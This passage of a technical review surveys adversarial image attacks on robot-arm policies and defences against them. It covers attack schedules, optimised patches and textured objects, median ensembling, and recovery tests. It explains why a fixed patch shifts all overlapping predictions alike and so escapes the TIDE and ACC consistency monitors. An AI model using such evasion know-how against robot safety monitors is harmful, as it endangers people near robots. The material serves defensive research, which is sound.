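*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested partial exposure on a policy for a robot arm. The study attacked ACT, the small chunk-predicting network from the surgical experiments, and Baku, another compact policy that learns from demonstrations. An attack succeeded if the simulated arm moved unsafely, for example by coming too close to a person, moving too fast or hitting an object it should not touch. The thresholds draw on an international standard for robots that work beside people.

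The attacker trains a separate network for each scenario. From the current images, this network computes a direction and size for the change in the action, and the attacker alters the pixels to push the policy's output that way. The network has to recompute the direction and size for each frame because a direction that was harmful at the start may be harmless once the arm and objects have moved.

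When every frame was altered, Baku moved unsafely in about 66% of the test sequences and ACT in 50%, averaged over nine scenarios of 20 sequences each. Rates in individual scenarios ranged from 10% to 100%. Each policy's task success fell to zero in five of the nine scenarios and by 20% to 65% in the other four.

Unsafe motion and task failure did not always occur together. In one scenario, Baku broke the safety limit in 70% of the sequences, but its success rate fell by only a fifth. In another, ACT moved unsafely in 20% of the sequences and never completed the task.

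Huang and colleagues compared the schedules in only one scenario, on Baku. The attacker altered every frame, every second frame, every third frame or an adaptive selection. The adaptive schedule depends on the size of the proposed change, which tends to be large early in a movement. The attacker alters frames often while the change is above a threshold and skips more frames as it shrinks. With this schedule, the attacker altered one frame in 3.05 on average.

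The adaptive schedule made the arm move unsafely in every sequence, as full exposure did, while the two fixed schedules succeeded less often. Attacking every third frame alters almost the same share of frames as the adaptive schedule, so the difference in their success must come from which frames the attacker picks. Lin and colleagues did not make this comparison. It favours early, concentrated attacks, at least when the attacker wants to set the arm moving in a particular direction.

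A single scenario is weak evidence, though, and some of the figures are odd. On Huang and colleagues' measure of how unusual the attacked actions are, altering every third frame scored about a quarter higher than altering every second frame. Full exposure in this scenario scored 4.7, whereas the highest value for Baku in the main results is 2.08. The comparison of schedules may therefore come from a different set-up.

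They also tried the attack on a physical arm, using ACT as the policy and altering every frame. They applied the attack to recorded image sequences and replayed the resulting actions on the arm, which made the unsafe movement in 4 of 10 trials. Because replay is open-loop, the trials show that a real arm can carry out the actions, but not that the attack would keep working as the view changed.

A policy that outputs action chunks uses only the images on which it is queried, so altering the images in between has no effect. With eight actions per query, an attacker who alters every second or every fourth image, counting from 0, affects every query. Altering every third or every sixth image affects one query in three, and altering only odd-numbered images affects none. For such policies, the number of altered queries is a better measure than the number of altered frames. The section on action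 chunks describes the effect of consecutive altered queries.

### When a physical object is in view

In the schedules so far, the attacker chooses which frames to alter. An attacker who puts a patch or a textured object on the table gives up most of this control. A wrist camera sees the object only while the hand points towards it and nothing blocks the view, so the robot's movements determine which frames show it. An action altered by the attack can therefore change whether the object appears in the next image.

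Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Patch*, using a gripper with a single wrist camera and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to reach for a soup can. The adversarial object was a mustard bottle with an optimised surface texture. For each setting, they ran 500 simulated episodes of 60 steps, starting only from positions where the policy succeeds without an attack.

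The texture was optimized for one of two objectives. The first was to make the policy's action differ as much as possible from the clean one and draw the policy's attention away from the can. The second was to make the gripper turn and move towards the bottle. Averaged over all starting distances, the gripper failed to reach the can in 15.2% of episodes with the first texture and in 81.8% with the second.

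Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the bottle stays in view. The first texture disturbs the robot only occasionally, and the policy recovers once the bottle leaves the camera's view. With the second, each wrong action moves the gripper closer to the bottle and keeps the bottle in view, so the texture continues to affect the policy.

The explanation is sensible, but Lee and colleagues do not report how often the bottle was visible. The average error in the gripper's movement was 0.04 with the first texture and 0.45 with the second. The first texture may have had little effect because the bottle soon left the picture, or because the texture was weak even in full view. Comparing the errors only in frames that show the bottle would distinguish these possibilities.

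The viewing angle also matters, and an adversarial object in view can have much less effect from one angle than from another. A flat patch looks smaller from the side, with half its full area at 60 degrees and about a sixth at 80 degrees. Lee and colleagues compared the bottle with a flat patch that they optimised in the same way. At angles below 10 degrees, where the camera faces the patch almost directly, the failure rates were similar, at 77% for the patch and 79% for the bottle. Between 70 and 90 degrees, they were 44.2% for the patch and 56.6% for the bottle. The gap at these wider angles was larger for how often the gripper was drawn to the adversarial object. That rate fell from 73% to 10.6% for the patch and from 78% to 34.2% for the bottle.

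Partly hiding the object also weakened the attack in tests on a physical robot. With 40% to 70% of the object covered, the robot missed its goal in 57% of trials in one setting, compared with 73% to 77% when the object was uncovered. In another setting, it missed in 50% of trials, compared with 60% to 63%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the differences are only three to six trials.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model the visibility of a flat patch on the table in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They fix a square with 25 cm sides under one of the objects the robot has to handle and compute where its corners appear in the main and wrist cameras. They then draw the patch only at pixels where it is closer to the camera than the rest of the scene. The object hides part of the patch at first, and the arm can hide more as it moves in.

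Liu and colleagues optimised their patch on the FastWAM policy, whose average success rate over four LIBERO suites fell from 95.5% to 35.3% or 32.5%, depending on the objective. A patch with a random pattern lowered it to 62.3%. The same kind of patch did more harm near a task object than elsewhere on the table. Timing could be one reason, since a wrist camera is likely to see a patch near the object just as the hand reaches for it. But the patch also changes the background around the object, which could make the object harder to recognise at any time.

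Some tests on real arms don't measure how the arm's movement affects whether the patch is in view. *PASA-KV* (2026) used a small arm with one camera at its head and one on its wrist. At every query, the software pasted the patch at a fixed place in the head camera's image and left the wrist image clean, so the patch stayed in view whatever the arm did.

No one seems to have published the share of frames in which a physical patch or object is visible during an episode. The method of Liu and colleagues already computes which pixels of the patch each camera can see, so counting the frames would take little extra work. Without that count, it is hard to compare a printed patch with any of the schedules in ARB4WM. A patch that a wrist camera sees in a quarter of the frames would probably be out of view for most of the approach and then fill much of the picture for a second or two around the grasp,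 rather than appear in every fourth frame.

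## How queued and overlapping action predictions spread or absorb an error

When a robot executes action chunks, one altered image can spoil every action until the next query. With eight actions per query, the 400 steps of the can task involve only 50 queries, so the attacker has fewer images to alter and the policy has fewer chances to detect that the hand is in the wrong place.

The damage from one bad chunk depends on whether its commands are relative or absolute. *SilentDrift* (2026), which studies attacks planted in a policy during training, analyzes relative commands. If each of K actions has an average error δ, the hand is off course by about K × δ at the end of the chunk, so an error of 1 mm per action becomes 8 mm after eight actions. With absolute commands, each action specifies a target position, so a constant error of 1 mm leaves the hand only 1 mm off, and the next correct target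 brings it back.

### When chunking limits compounding error

Researchers adopted chunks because they make robots more reliable when there is no attacker. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT, the chunk-predicting network used in several of the attack experiments. On two simulated two-arm tasks, ACT's average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, or two seconds of motion. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400 actions, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to the robot not reacting to the scene.

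Their explanation is that a policy that predicts chunks of k actions makes k times fewer decisions. In the earlier bound, the chance of at least one mistake falls from Tε to (T/k)ε, so the bound on the extra cost falls from T²ε to T²ε/k. For T = 400, ε = 0.001 and k = 8, it falls from 160 steps to 20. This assumes that a whole chunk is no more likely to contain a mistake than a single action, which is a lot to assume because the later actions in a chunk are executed longer after the image was taken.

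Zhang and colleagues give a different reason in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection*. If the arm is stable under fixed commands, an offset can shrink during a chunk before the learned policy's imperfect feedback can enlarge it again.

As a simplified illustration, suppose an offset shrinks by 10% per step under fixed commands and each query triples the remaining offset.

- With a query at every step, the offset grows by a factor of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 per step.
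- With chunks of eight actions, it grows by a factor of 3 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 1.3 per chunk.
- With chunks of 11 actions, the factor is about 0.94, so the offset shrinks.

If each query multiplied the offset by nine instead of three, chunks of 21 actions would be enough, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of that factor. This length is the number of actions the arm executes before the next query, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a policy that predicts long chunks but executes only the first action of each.

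This kind of stability would also limit the after-effects of an attack, because the influence of wrong commands fades once they stop. It does not help with a fallen can or with relative commands. While the attack lasts, a long chunk also gives each wrong prediction more time to move the arm. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes how many actions to execute before the next query as an important but underexplored question.

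### Acting on older images

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) question whether the arm needs to execute chunks. They compared chunked policies with delayed policies, which compute a new action at every step from an image several steps old, and with a third version that picks a random delay at each step. The table gives success rates in percent without an attack. LIBERO-90 is a suite of 90 tasks from the same benchmark as LIBERO-Goal.

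| Task or suite | Newest image only | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool hanging | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay recovers much of the benefit of chunking, and a random delay recovers nearly all of it. The pattern was the same in three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per method. But at 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies no longer matched chunked ones.

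Lazzati and colleagues offer three reasons. One is that human demonstrators pause. In a drawer-opening task, they stopped for several steps at the handle, and a policy that receives only the current image cannot tell how long it has already waited. Another is that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from images taken varying numbers of steps earlier, so it behaves like a group of slightly different policies whose errors partly cancel.

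The remaining reason is that an older image shows a state in which less error has built up, so it is closer to the demonstrations. In the worst-case analysis, the error of a policy that uses only the newest image can grow as 2^H over H steps, while a chunk or delay of k steps lowers the bound to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, these are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Neither is a prediction for a real arm, but chunks and delays improve the bound equally.

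Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that executing actions without feedback is the key. They also require an arm that is stable under fixed commands, while the worst case of Lazzati and colleagues does not. Both accounts imply that a policy that always acts on the newest image is the most exposed to its own errors.

An attack can reverse the advantage of older images. A policy that acts on images five steps old would still use clean images for the first five steps of an attack, but it would keep using altered ones for five steps after the attack ends, when the newest image is already reliable. Lazzati and colleagues did not attack their policies, so this is only a deduction from how delays work.

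### Averaging overlapping predictions

A robot that executes whole chunks can move jerkily, because each new image takes effect abruptly. Zhao and colleagues therefore added temporal ensembling, a weighted mean of the predictions that several chunks make for the same step. At every step, ACT does the following:

1. It predicts a chunk of k actions from the current image.
2. It stores each action under the step for which it is meant.
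3. It collects all stored predictions for the current step, of which there are up to k.
4. It executes their mean, with weights exp(−m × i), where i numbers the predictions in order of age.

Zhao and colleagues number the predictions from the oldest, which gives it the largest weight, while Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, numbers them from the newest. The choice hardly matters for the seven or eight predictions in most of Jiang's experiments, because with m = 0.01 their weights differ by at most 7%.

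Averaging seven independent random errors typically gives an error √7, or about 2.6, times smaller than a single one. *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) accordingly gives robustness as one reason for using temporal ensembling. This calculation does not apply to errors that an attacker deliberately makes large.

Stored predictions also let an altered image affect later actions. Jiang's main set-up queries a diffusion policy every two steps and gets 15 usable actions each time, so an altered image can affect the next 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds at 20 steps a second. Suppose the image shifts all 15 predictions by the same amount and the other predictions stay correct. Counting from step 0, the shifted prediction is one of eight averaged equally at each even step and one of seven at each odd step. The shifts in the averaged actions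 therefore add up to 8 × 1/8 + 7 × 1/7 = 2 times the original shift.

Without averaging, the same image would fully determine two actions. With relative commands, averaging therefore spreads the displacement over a longer time without reducing the total, though the slower drift gives later queries a chance to correct it. With absolute commands, averaging does reduce the error, because the target never moves by more than a seventh of the shift.

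When the system in *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) detects a failure, it moves the arm back to an earlier safe position and clears the stored predictions before the policy restarts, so that the old plan cannot influence the new attempt.

### Seven predictions, two of them corrupted

Suppose that at one step of the can task, seven predictions for the hand's sideways displacement are, from oldest to newest, 0.9, 1.2, 0.7, 1.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.0 mm. Their mean and median are both 1.0 mm. An attacker then alters the images used for the newest predictions. The table uses a plain mean. The exponential weights would change its second row by only about 0.05 mm.

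| Corrupted predictions | New values (mm) | Mean (mm) | Median (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 newest | 8, 9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 newest | 80, 90 | 25.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 newest | 7, 8, 9 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 newest | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| All 7, shifted by 5 mm | 5.7 to 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When overlapping predictions are averaged, a single corrupted one can shift the mean by any amount if its error is large enough. With seven equally weighted predictions, the mean shifts by a seventh of that error. In practice the arm's limits restrict the resulting motion, but the hand may then be moving as fast as it can in the wrong direction.

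The median stays between the smallest and largest clean values, however large the corrupted values are, as long as fewer than half of the predictions are corrupted. If two of seven predictions are corrupted, for example, a median above every clean value would have all five clean predictions below it, but at most three of seven values can be below the median. The same reasoning rules out a median below every clean value.

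The guarantee fails when exactly half of an even number of predictions are corrupted, because the median is the average of the two middle values and one of them may be corrupted. The guarantee also applies to each number in the action separately. The combined action is usually one that no single query predicted, though Jiang found that it lay close to one of the predictions.

### Success rates with the mean and the median

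Jiang replaced the weighted mean with the median, without retraining, and compared the two in simulation. In the main experiments, the attacker alters a burst of consecutive queries, leaves the next few alone, and repeats the pattern. Each altered image has its own perturbation, which changes each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The attacker has full knowledge of the policy and computes each perturbation in 200 small steps.

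The table shows success rates for a diffusion policy on the can task. Without an attack, the rates are 0.96 to 1.00.

| Actions executed per query | Predictions per step | Altered queries | Success with mean | Success with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 of every 15 | 0.520 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 7 or 8 | 2 of every 7 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 7 or 8 | 3 of every 7 | 0.335 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 7 or 8 | 4 of every 7 | 0.220 | 0.300 |
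| 3 | 5 | 2 of every 5 | 0.300 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 of every 3 | 0.320 | 0.560 |

The row for three altered queries in seven uses 200 episodes per rule, and the other rows use 50. Both rules started from the same states. Of those 200 episodes, 78 succeeded only with the median and 10 only with the mean.

The median's advantage shrinks once most of the predictions are corrupted, as expected. Even with three altered queries in every seven, the median is not fully protected, because a step with eight predictions can include four corrupted ones. This happens when the eight consecutive queries behind the step contain one whole burst and the start of the next.

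Jiang also checked the mechanism directly in 53,704 time steps where some, but fewer than half, of the predictions were corrupted. The median always stayed within the range of the clean predictions, but the mean fell outside it in 81% to 93% of these steps, depending on the condition.

Across 25 combinations of task, policy design and number of altered queries, the median never did worse than the mean, and Jiang counts 15 of the differences as statistically significant. One task was PushT, where a simulated round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In the lift task, every episode succeeded under both rules. On clean images, the median changed the score by between −0.04 and +0.07, which chance could explain.

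With two of every seven queries altered by a 20-step attack, the median raised an ACT policy's success rate on the can task from 0.010 to 0.595. Under the 200-step attack, the policy failed every episode with or without the median, so the median helps only if the policy still works some of the time.

The median also helps against accidental faults. When two of every seven queries received a blank image, as can happen if a camera times out, success on the can task fell from 1.00 to 0.510 with the mean, but was 0.690 with the median. With three blank images in seven, success was 0.120 with the mean and only 0.185 with the median. Jiang explains that a policy without a usable image often predicts a wrong action that still lies within the range of the clean predictions, so the median does not exclude it.

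An attacker has the same freedom within the clean range. Jiang simulated an extreme case in which every corrupted prediction takes the value that moves the median as far as possible. One version of the attacker chooses a direction at each step, and the other always pushes the same way.

| Task | Altered queries | Success, direction chosen at each step | Success, constant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
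| Can | 2 of every 7 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| Can | 3 of every 7 | 0.955 | 0.880 |
| Square | 3 of every 7 | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| Square | 4 of every 7 | 0.840 | 0.760 |

Consistent with the earlier worked example, pushing in a constant direction did more damage in all four cases, and the difference was clear in the two with three altered queries. The policy still succeeded in at least 65% of episodes, because the clean predictions are close together and leave the attacker little room.

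These results all come from simulations in one single-author preprint. Repeating one 50-episode condition from the same starting states changed its success rate by 0.08, so only the larger differences in the tables are reliable. Each run used a fixed interval between queries, but on a real robot the interval may vary with computing delays.

### How hard the attacker tries

A defence can look good simply because the attack was weak. Jiang tested this with the adversarial patch that Chen and colleagues released with their attack on diffusion policies. On the can task, the success rate was 0.175 under the released patch and 0.185 under a new patch made with the published settings. Jiang then raised the step size, the amount by which each round of optimisation changes a pixel, without changing the number of rounds. A fivefold increase lowered success to 0.030 and a fiftyfold increase lowered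 it to 0.025, so the published patch was far from the strongest that the same method could produce. On the square task, the larger step size lowered success from 0.700 to 0.475.

This difference affects how well the retrained visual encoder of Xu and colleagues works. Jiang applied their recipe to a diffusion policy. On the can task, it restored 44% of the lost success against the released patch (success rose from 0.175 to 0.535) but 7.3% against the patch with the largest step size (0.025 to 0.095). On the square task, it restored 60% against the released patch and 26% against the one with the largest step size.

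Retraining reduced the encoder's response to small pixel changes to about a tenth of its earlier strength in the can task and a fifth in the square task. But the attack uses only the direction in which each pixel should change, not the strength of the response, and the best direction remained broadly similar. The attacker can therefore take steps of the same size as before. Jiang did not repeat the test on OpenVLA.

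The median held up better than the retrained encoder when the attacker used more steps to compute each perturbation. On the can task, with two in seven queries altered, the median restored 82%, 75% and 78% of the lost success against perturbations computed in 50, 200 and 500 steps. The retrained encoder restored 9%, 13% and −11% under the same attacks, and chance could explain each of these results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the encoder, which was trained on a fixed patch rather than on perturbations computed for each query.

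### A shift that all predictions share

The median works only if some predictions are clean, and a patch that stays in view may leave none. The last row of the worked case shows the most difficult form, in which the attack makes every prediction 5 mm too large, and therefore the median and the mean as well. Any rule whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs passes the whole error on to the arm.

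Comparing the predictions with each other also fails to reveal the error, because the attack shifts them all by the same 5 mm. If one prediction was 0.3 mm larger than another before the attack, it is still 0.3 mm larger afterwards. Comparing a prediction with the average fails too, since the average shifts by the same amount. An unattacked policy that correctly moves the hand 5 mm further would produce exactly the same predictions, so a check needs other information to tell the two cases apart, such as the can's position according to another sensor.

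This is a problem for monitors that look for disagreement between chunks. Zheng and colleagues use a monitor called TIDE, which computes the mean squared difference between the newest chunk and the averaged plan from one step earlier, and raises an alarm when that difference exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses action chunk consistency (ACC), the average difference between the overlapping parts of successive chunks relative to the arm's speed. Because a policy may sometimes have good reason to change its plan, ACC smooths the result over time and reacts to lasting disagreement.

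Jiang rebuilt both monitors and set their thresholds from 500 clean episodes. In a test where a patch lowered the success rate to 0.04, TIDE raised no alarm and ACC raised one in 2% of episodes. Still, a randomly chosen attacked episode had a 0.85 to 0.96 probability of scoring higher than a clean one, so the patch must have caused some disagreement, though usually too little to cross the thresholds. Lower thresholds would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

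The median did no better under the released patch. Success was 0.19 with either rule, and the outcomes differed in only three of 200 episodes. A patch fixed in the scene looks much the same in every image, so it shifts the overlapping predictions in nearly the same way.

The result was different when the attacker computed a new perturbation for every query. The errors pointed in similar directions but varied in size, so the predictions still disagreed. Both monitors raised an alarm in 98% of episodes on the can task, where the policy's success rate was zero. On the square task, where success fell to 0.18, TIDE raised an alarm in 30% of episodes and ACC in 92%. Altering every image is therefore not enough to avoid detection unless the predictions still agree.

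A patch that comes into view halfway through an episode should be easier to detect than one present from the start. In Jiang's main set-up, predictions stored before the patch appeared would differ from the new ones for up to 14 steps, and the median would stay among the clean predictions for roughly the first half of that time. Jiang did not test this case.

Seligmann and colleagues pair ACC with a second check that measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those on the training data. This check can raise an alarm even when the actions look smooth and consistent, so it might detect a patch that ACC misses. Jiang tested only ACC. An attacker with access to the model could also try to keep these features close to normal.

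### Policies with no overlap to use

The median can replace the mean only if the robot combines several predictions for the same step. OpenVLA returns one action per query, so it has no predictions to combine. OpenVLA-OFT has no overlapping predictions either if it executes all eight actions in a chunk before predicting the next chunk.

π₀ predicts 50 actions and, according to Jiang's account of the model's publication, executes 16 or 25 before the next query and discards the rest. Its developers tried temporal ensembling and found that it lowered performance. Lazzati and colleagues saw a similar cost in the tool-hanging task, where averaging the overlapping predictions gave a success rate of 42.2%, compared with 75.2% for ordinary chunks. If π₀ did combine its predictions, it would have three or four per step with 16 executed actions, and the median could then tolerate one corrupted prediction.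 With 25 executed actions it would have two, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean.

π₀ does not average overlapping predictions, but ACC can still check their consistency by comparing the discarded actions with the next chunk. Errors can also persist without stored predictions. Wu and colleagues found that the effects of a patch outlast the patch on OpenVLA, which does not predict chunks, as well as on the chunked OpenVLA-OFT.

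## Whether the robot recovers once the patch is gone

Removing an adversarial patch corrects the image but leaves the arm and the objects where the attack put them. The episode can succeed only if the policy can complete the task from that state.

Attacking every frame can't show whether the robot recovers. Zhang and colleagues stopped their attacks halfway through the episode, but their agents' memory may still have held errors from the attacked half. Wu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a policy without such memory. They put the EDPA patch into both camera views for part of an episode, then removed it and let the same policy finish on clean images. They always removed the patch between two action chunks, so the robot had no queued actions left from a patched image. Any remaining harm therefore had to come from the state in which the attack had left the arm and the scene.

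### Continuing from a saved state

Let Q(s, H) be the probability that the policy, given clean images, completes the task from state s within H more steps. Both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, so Q is either 0 or 1. The recovery rate is the average of Q over the episodes.

Wu and colleagues ran each episode several times from the same start: with the adversarial patch, without any disturbance, and with three other disturbances described below. At a given boundary between chunks, they saved the state each run had reached, then continued every run from its own saved state on clean images, with the same number of steps left. For example, if the budget is 520 steps and they save at step 98, each run has 422 steps to finish.

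They also had to decide when an attack begins. A patch can be in the picture for a while before it affects the actions much. Counting from the first patched frame would lump together episodes in which the policy has been going wrong for two seconds and episodes in which it has only just started. At each boundary, they therefore measured the size of the action deviation as

dₜ = m(π(R(sₜ) ⊕ δ) − π(R(sₜ))).

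Here R(sₜ) is the clean image of state sₜ, ⊕ δ pastes in the patch, and m takes the mean absolute value of the numbers in the difference. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of the same measurements made with a patch of random pixels. The attack onset, t*, is the first boundary at which both dₜ and dₜ₊₁ exceed τ.

If τ is 0.05 and the deviations at successive boundaries are 0.02, 0.07, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.11, the onset is the fourth boundary, because the deviation falls back below τ after the 0.07 at the second. In LIBERO-Goal, the median onset was step 10, the first boundary that Wu and colleagues evaluated, when the robot had hardly interacted with the scene. In LIBERO-Long it was step 58, six chunks later.

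### What a simulator snapshot leaves out

The comparison works only if a run continues from its saved state exactly as it would have without the interruption. Wu and colleagues found that a standard LIBERO snapshot does not achieve this. It stores the state of the physics but omits three things:

- the command held inside the gripper's own controller,
- the images and arm readings that the policy was due to receive at that boundary,
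- some variables that determine where fixtures stand and how the simulator draws the scene.

If a restart left out the gripper command, the first action afterwards could differ by 0.148 on the normalised scale, about 7% of the full range. If it left out the fixture variables, a pixel could differ by up to 198 of the 255 brightness levels, even when the stored physics was identical. Attackers often limit a per-frame perturbation to about 8 levels, so an incomplete restart could disturb the policy more than an attack does. A researcher could mistake the restart's effect for a lasting effect of the patch.

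Wu and colleagues therefore saved four items, z = (x, h, v, o): the physics, the controller's variables, the missing fixture and display variables, and the observation. The policy used the stored observation for its first query after a restart. To check a saved state, they restarted the run from it without changing anything else. They used the state only if the run repeated the original actions exactly, ended at the same step and had the same outcome.

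They also found that OpenVLA-OFT needs a modified build of a standard software library, which has the same version number as the ordinary build. Before attacking the policy, they confirmed that their set-up reproduced its published success rate on clean images.

### The comparison runs

A lower recovery rate after an attack could have several ordinary causes. Each comparison run tests one of them:

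- A clean run has no disturbance. If it succeeds after the restart, the restart does no harm and the remaining steps are enough.
- A random patch covers the same pixels as the adversarial patch but has random content. It tests whether an unfamiliar square that hides part of the image is enough to cause the loss.
- Random-direction errors need no patch. At each boundary, the policy computes its action from a clean image, and the experimenters add an error of the same mean absolute size as the adversarial patch caused at that boundary. The direction of the error is random and changes every time. This run tests whether the size of the errors is enough.
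- Fixed-direction errors have the same sizes but keep one random direction for the whole episode. They test whether a steady push is enough.

At each boundary, the two runs with added errors receive an error the same size as the deviation the patch caused there in the attacked run. If the patch causes deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in one episode, both runs receive errors of those sizes in that order. The commanded errors match, but the simulator cuts off any part of an action that exceeds the permitted range, so the errors the arm carries out can differ somewhat.

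### Recovery after zero to five more chunks

With the adversarial patch in view for the whole episode, the success rate fell from 91.0% to 9.0% in LIBERO-Long and from 94.0% to 20.0% in LIBERO-Goal. With a random patch, it was 80.0% in LIBERO-Long and 95.0% in LIBERO-Goal. Wu and colleagues then removed the disturbances at the onset, or one, two or five chunks (0.4, 0.8 or 2 seconds) later. The table shows recovery rates in percent, starting from 100 episodes per suite. Clean runs recovered in 100% of episodes in every row.

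| Suite | Removal | Episodes compared | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction errors | Random-direction errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | At onset | 77 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Long | 0.4 s later | 75 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Long | 0.8 s later | 74 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Long | 2 s later | 69 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| Goal | At onset | 93 | 96.8 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
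| Goal | 0.4 s later | 92 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 97.8 |
| Goal | 0.8 s later | 92 | 75.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| Goal | 2 s later | 89 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

In LIBERO-Long, the policy could not finish 44 of the 69 episodes even when it received clean images from two seconds after the patch's onset. Much of the harm that the patch does over a whole episode is therefore determined within those two seconds. After the other disturbances, the policy could still finish at least 85% of episodes in both suites.

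In LIBERO-Long, the gap between the adversarial patch and the fixed-direction errors is 50.7 percentage points after two seconds (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3), and it is positive in all ten tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, the gap is positive in nine tasks and zero in the tenth, so a few unusual tasks do not account for the result.

In LIBERO-Goal, an attack that ends within 0.4 seconds of the onset does hardly any lasting harm. The median onset in that suite is at the start of the episode, when the hand is usually still in open space. In LIBERO-Long, however, 17 of the 77 episodes did not recover even when the patch disappeared at the onset. The onset can, by definition, come some time after the first patched frame, so errors too small to cross the threshold may already have added up.

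Fixed-direction errors did only slightly more harm than errors in changing directions. After two seconds, the difference was two episodes out of 69 in LIBERO-Long and seven out of 89 in LIBERO-Goal. Fixed-direction errors may have moved the hand farther, as in the earlier worked example, but the policy could usually still handle the extra distance.

### The same test on OpenVLA

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the original OpenVLA, which returns one action per query. They saved its states every eight steps to keep the attacks as long as before. It succeeded in 54.2% of LIBERO-Long episodes with clean images, 24.2% with a random patch in view throughout, and 0.8% with the adversarial patch.

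Of 34 episodes compared at the onset, 29.4% recovered after the adversarial patch and 55.9% after the random one. Two seconds later, the rates were 3.0% (1 of 33 episodes) and 42.4% (14 of 33). This gap of 39.4 points has a wide confidence interval, from 24.2 to 57.6 points.

The lasting effect therefore doesn't depend on action chunks, though chunks may still make recovery harder. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several policies from states where a run had gone wrong without an attacker. The policies recovered less often as the number of actions executed per query rose from 4 to 32.

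The OpenVLA result is weaker than the one for OpenVLA-OFT. Wu and colleagues' only control was the random patch, so it is unclear whether errors of the same size would have done as much harm. The random patch also does considerable lasting harm to this policy. The policy's success rates correspond to 65, 29 and 1 successes in 120 episodes, so the comparison would include only about half of the episodes that it can complete on clean images. Because the two policies share a backbone, they are not independent examples.

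### Why the attacked states are worse

Wu and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism, but they measured several features of the attacked runs that might explain it.

The errors kept their direction more consistently with the adversarial patch than with the random patch. Cosine similarity between the action deviations at neighbouring boundaries measures this consistency, and is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In LIBERO-Long, the average was 0.813 for the adversarial patch and 0.370 for the random patch, which correspond to angles of about 36° and 68°. In LIBERO-Goal, the averages were 0.699 and 0.241.

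The patch thus pushes in a fairly steady direction, even though it isn't designed to target any particular action. This steadiness alone can't explain the lasting harm, because most episodes with fixed-direction errors recover, and the direction of those errors never changes.

Contact with the scene is another possible reason for the drop in recovery, since it gives the arm more chances to knock or shift something. In LIBERO-Long, attacked robots spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with the scene, compared with 3.9 under the random patch and 0.5 in clean runs. In LIBERO-Goal, contact was negligible in all conditions, yet recovery fell almost as far. Contact may well matter in the longer tasks, but it can't be the general cause. It could also be a by-product, since a hand in the wrong place is more likely to touch things.

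Wu and colleagues conclude that the robots mostly failed because they couldn't finish in the time left, rather than because the attack had changed the scene irreversibly. They base this on two observations: no object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ended because it used up its steps.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. An unsuccessful LIBERO episode normally continues until the steps run out, whatever went wrong. A bottle lying on its side is still in the workspace, and the robot may spend the remaining steps trying to grasp it as if it were upright. Comparing object positions in the attacked and clean states when the patch is removed would be more informative, and the saved states already contain those positions.

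The adversarial patch may also cause harm through which numbers in the action it changes, rather than through the size of its errors. The measure m averages the error over all the numbers in the action. In an action of seven numbers, an error of 0.7 in the gripper command alone and an error of 0.1 in every number both give m = 0.1. The first could open the gripper and drop the object, while the second might only nudge the hand. A random direction usually spreads the error over many of the numbers.

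The patch may also cancel corrections. Suppose the hand is 5 mm too far to the left. On a clean image the policy would move it 5 mm to the right, but the patch hides the offset and the policy continues straight. The patched action then differs from the clean one by 5 mm to the left, which exactly cancels the correction the robot needed. A random error of the same size would rarely cancel the correction so precisely. In the runs with added errors, the policy bases every action on a clean image and keeps steering back, whereas under the patch it could lose that ability while the patch is in view.

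Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to record the deviations from an attacked episode and add them to the clean actions in a different episode of the same task. The deviations would keep their size, steadiness and share of gripper errors but would no longer depend on what the hand is doing. If most robots then recovered, the link between the error and the current scene would be the likely cause of the failure to recover. If they did not, the direction or content of the errors would be enough to prevent recovery.

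### What counts as unrecoverable

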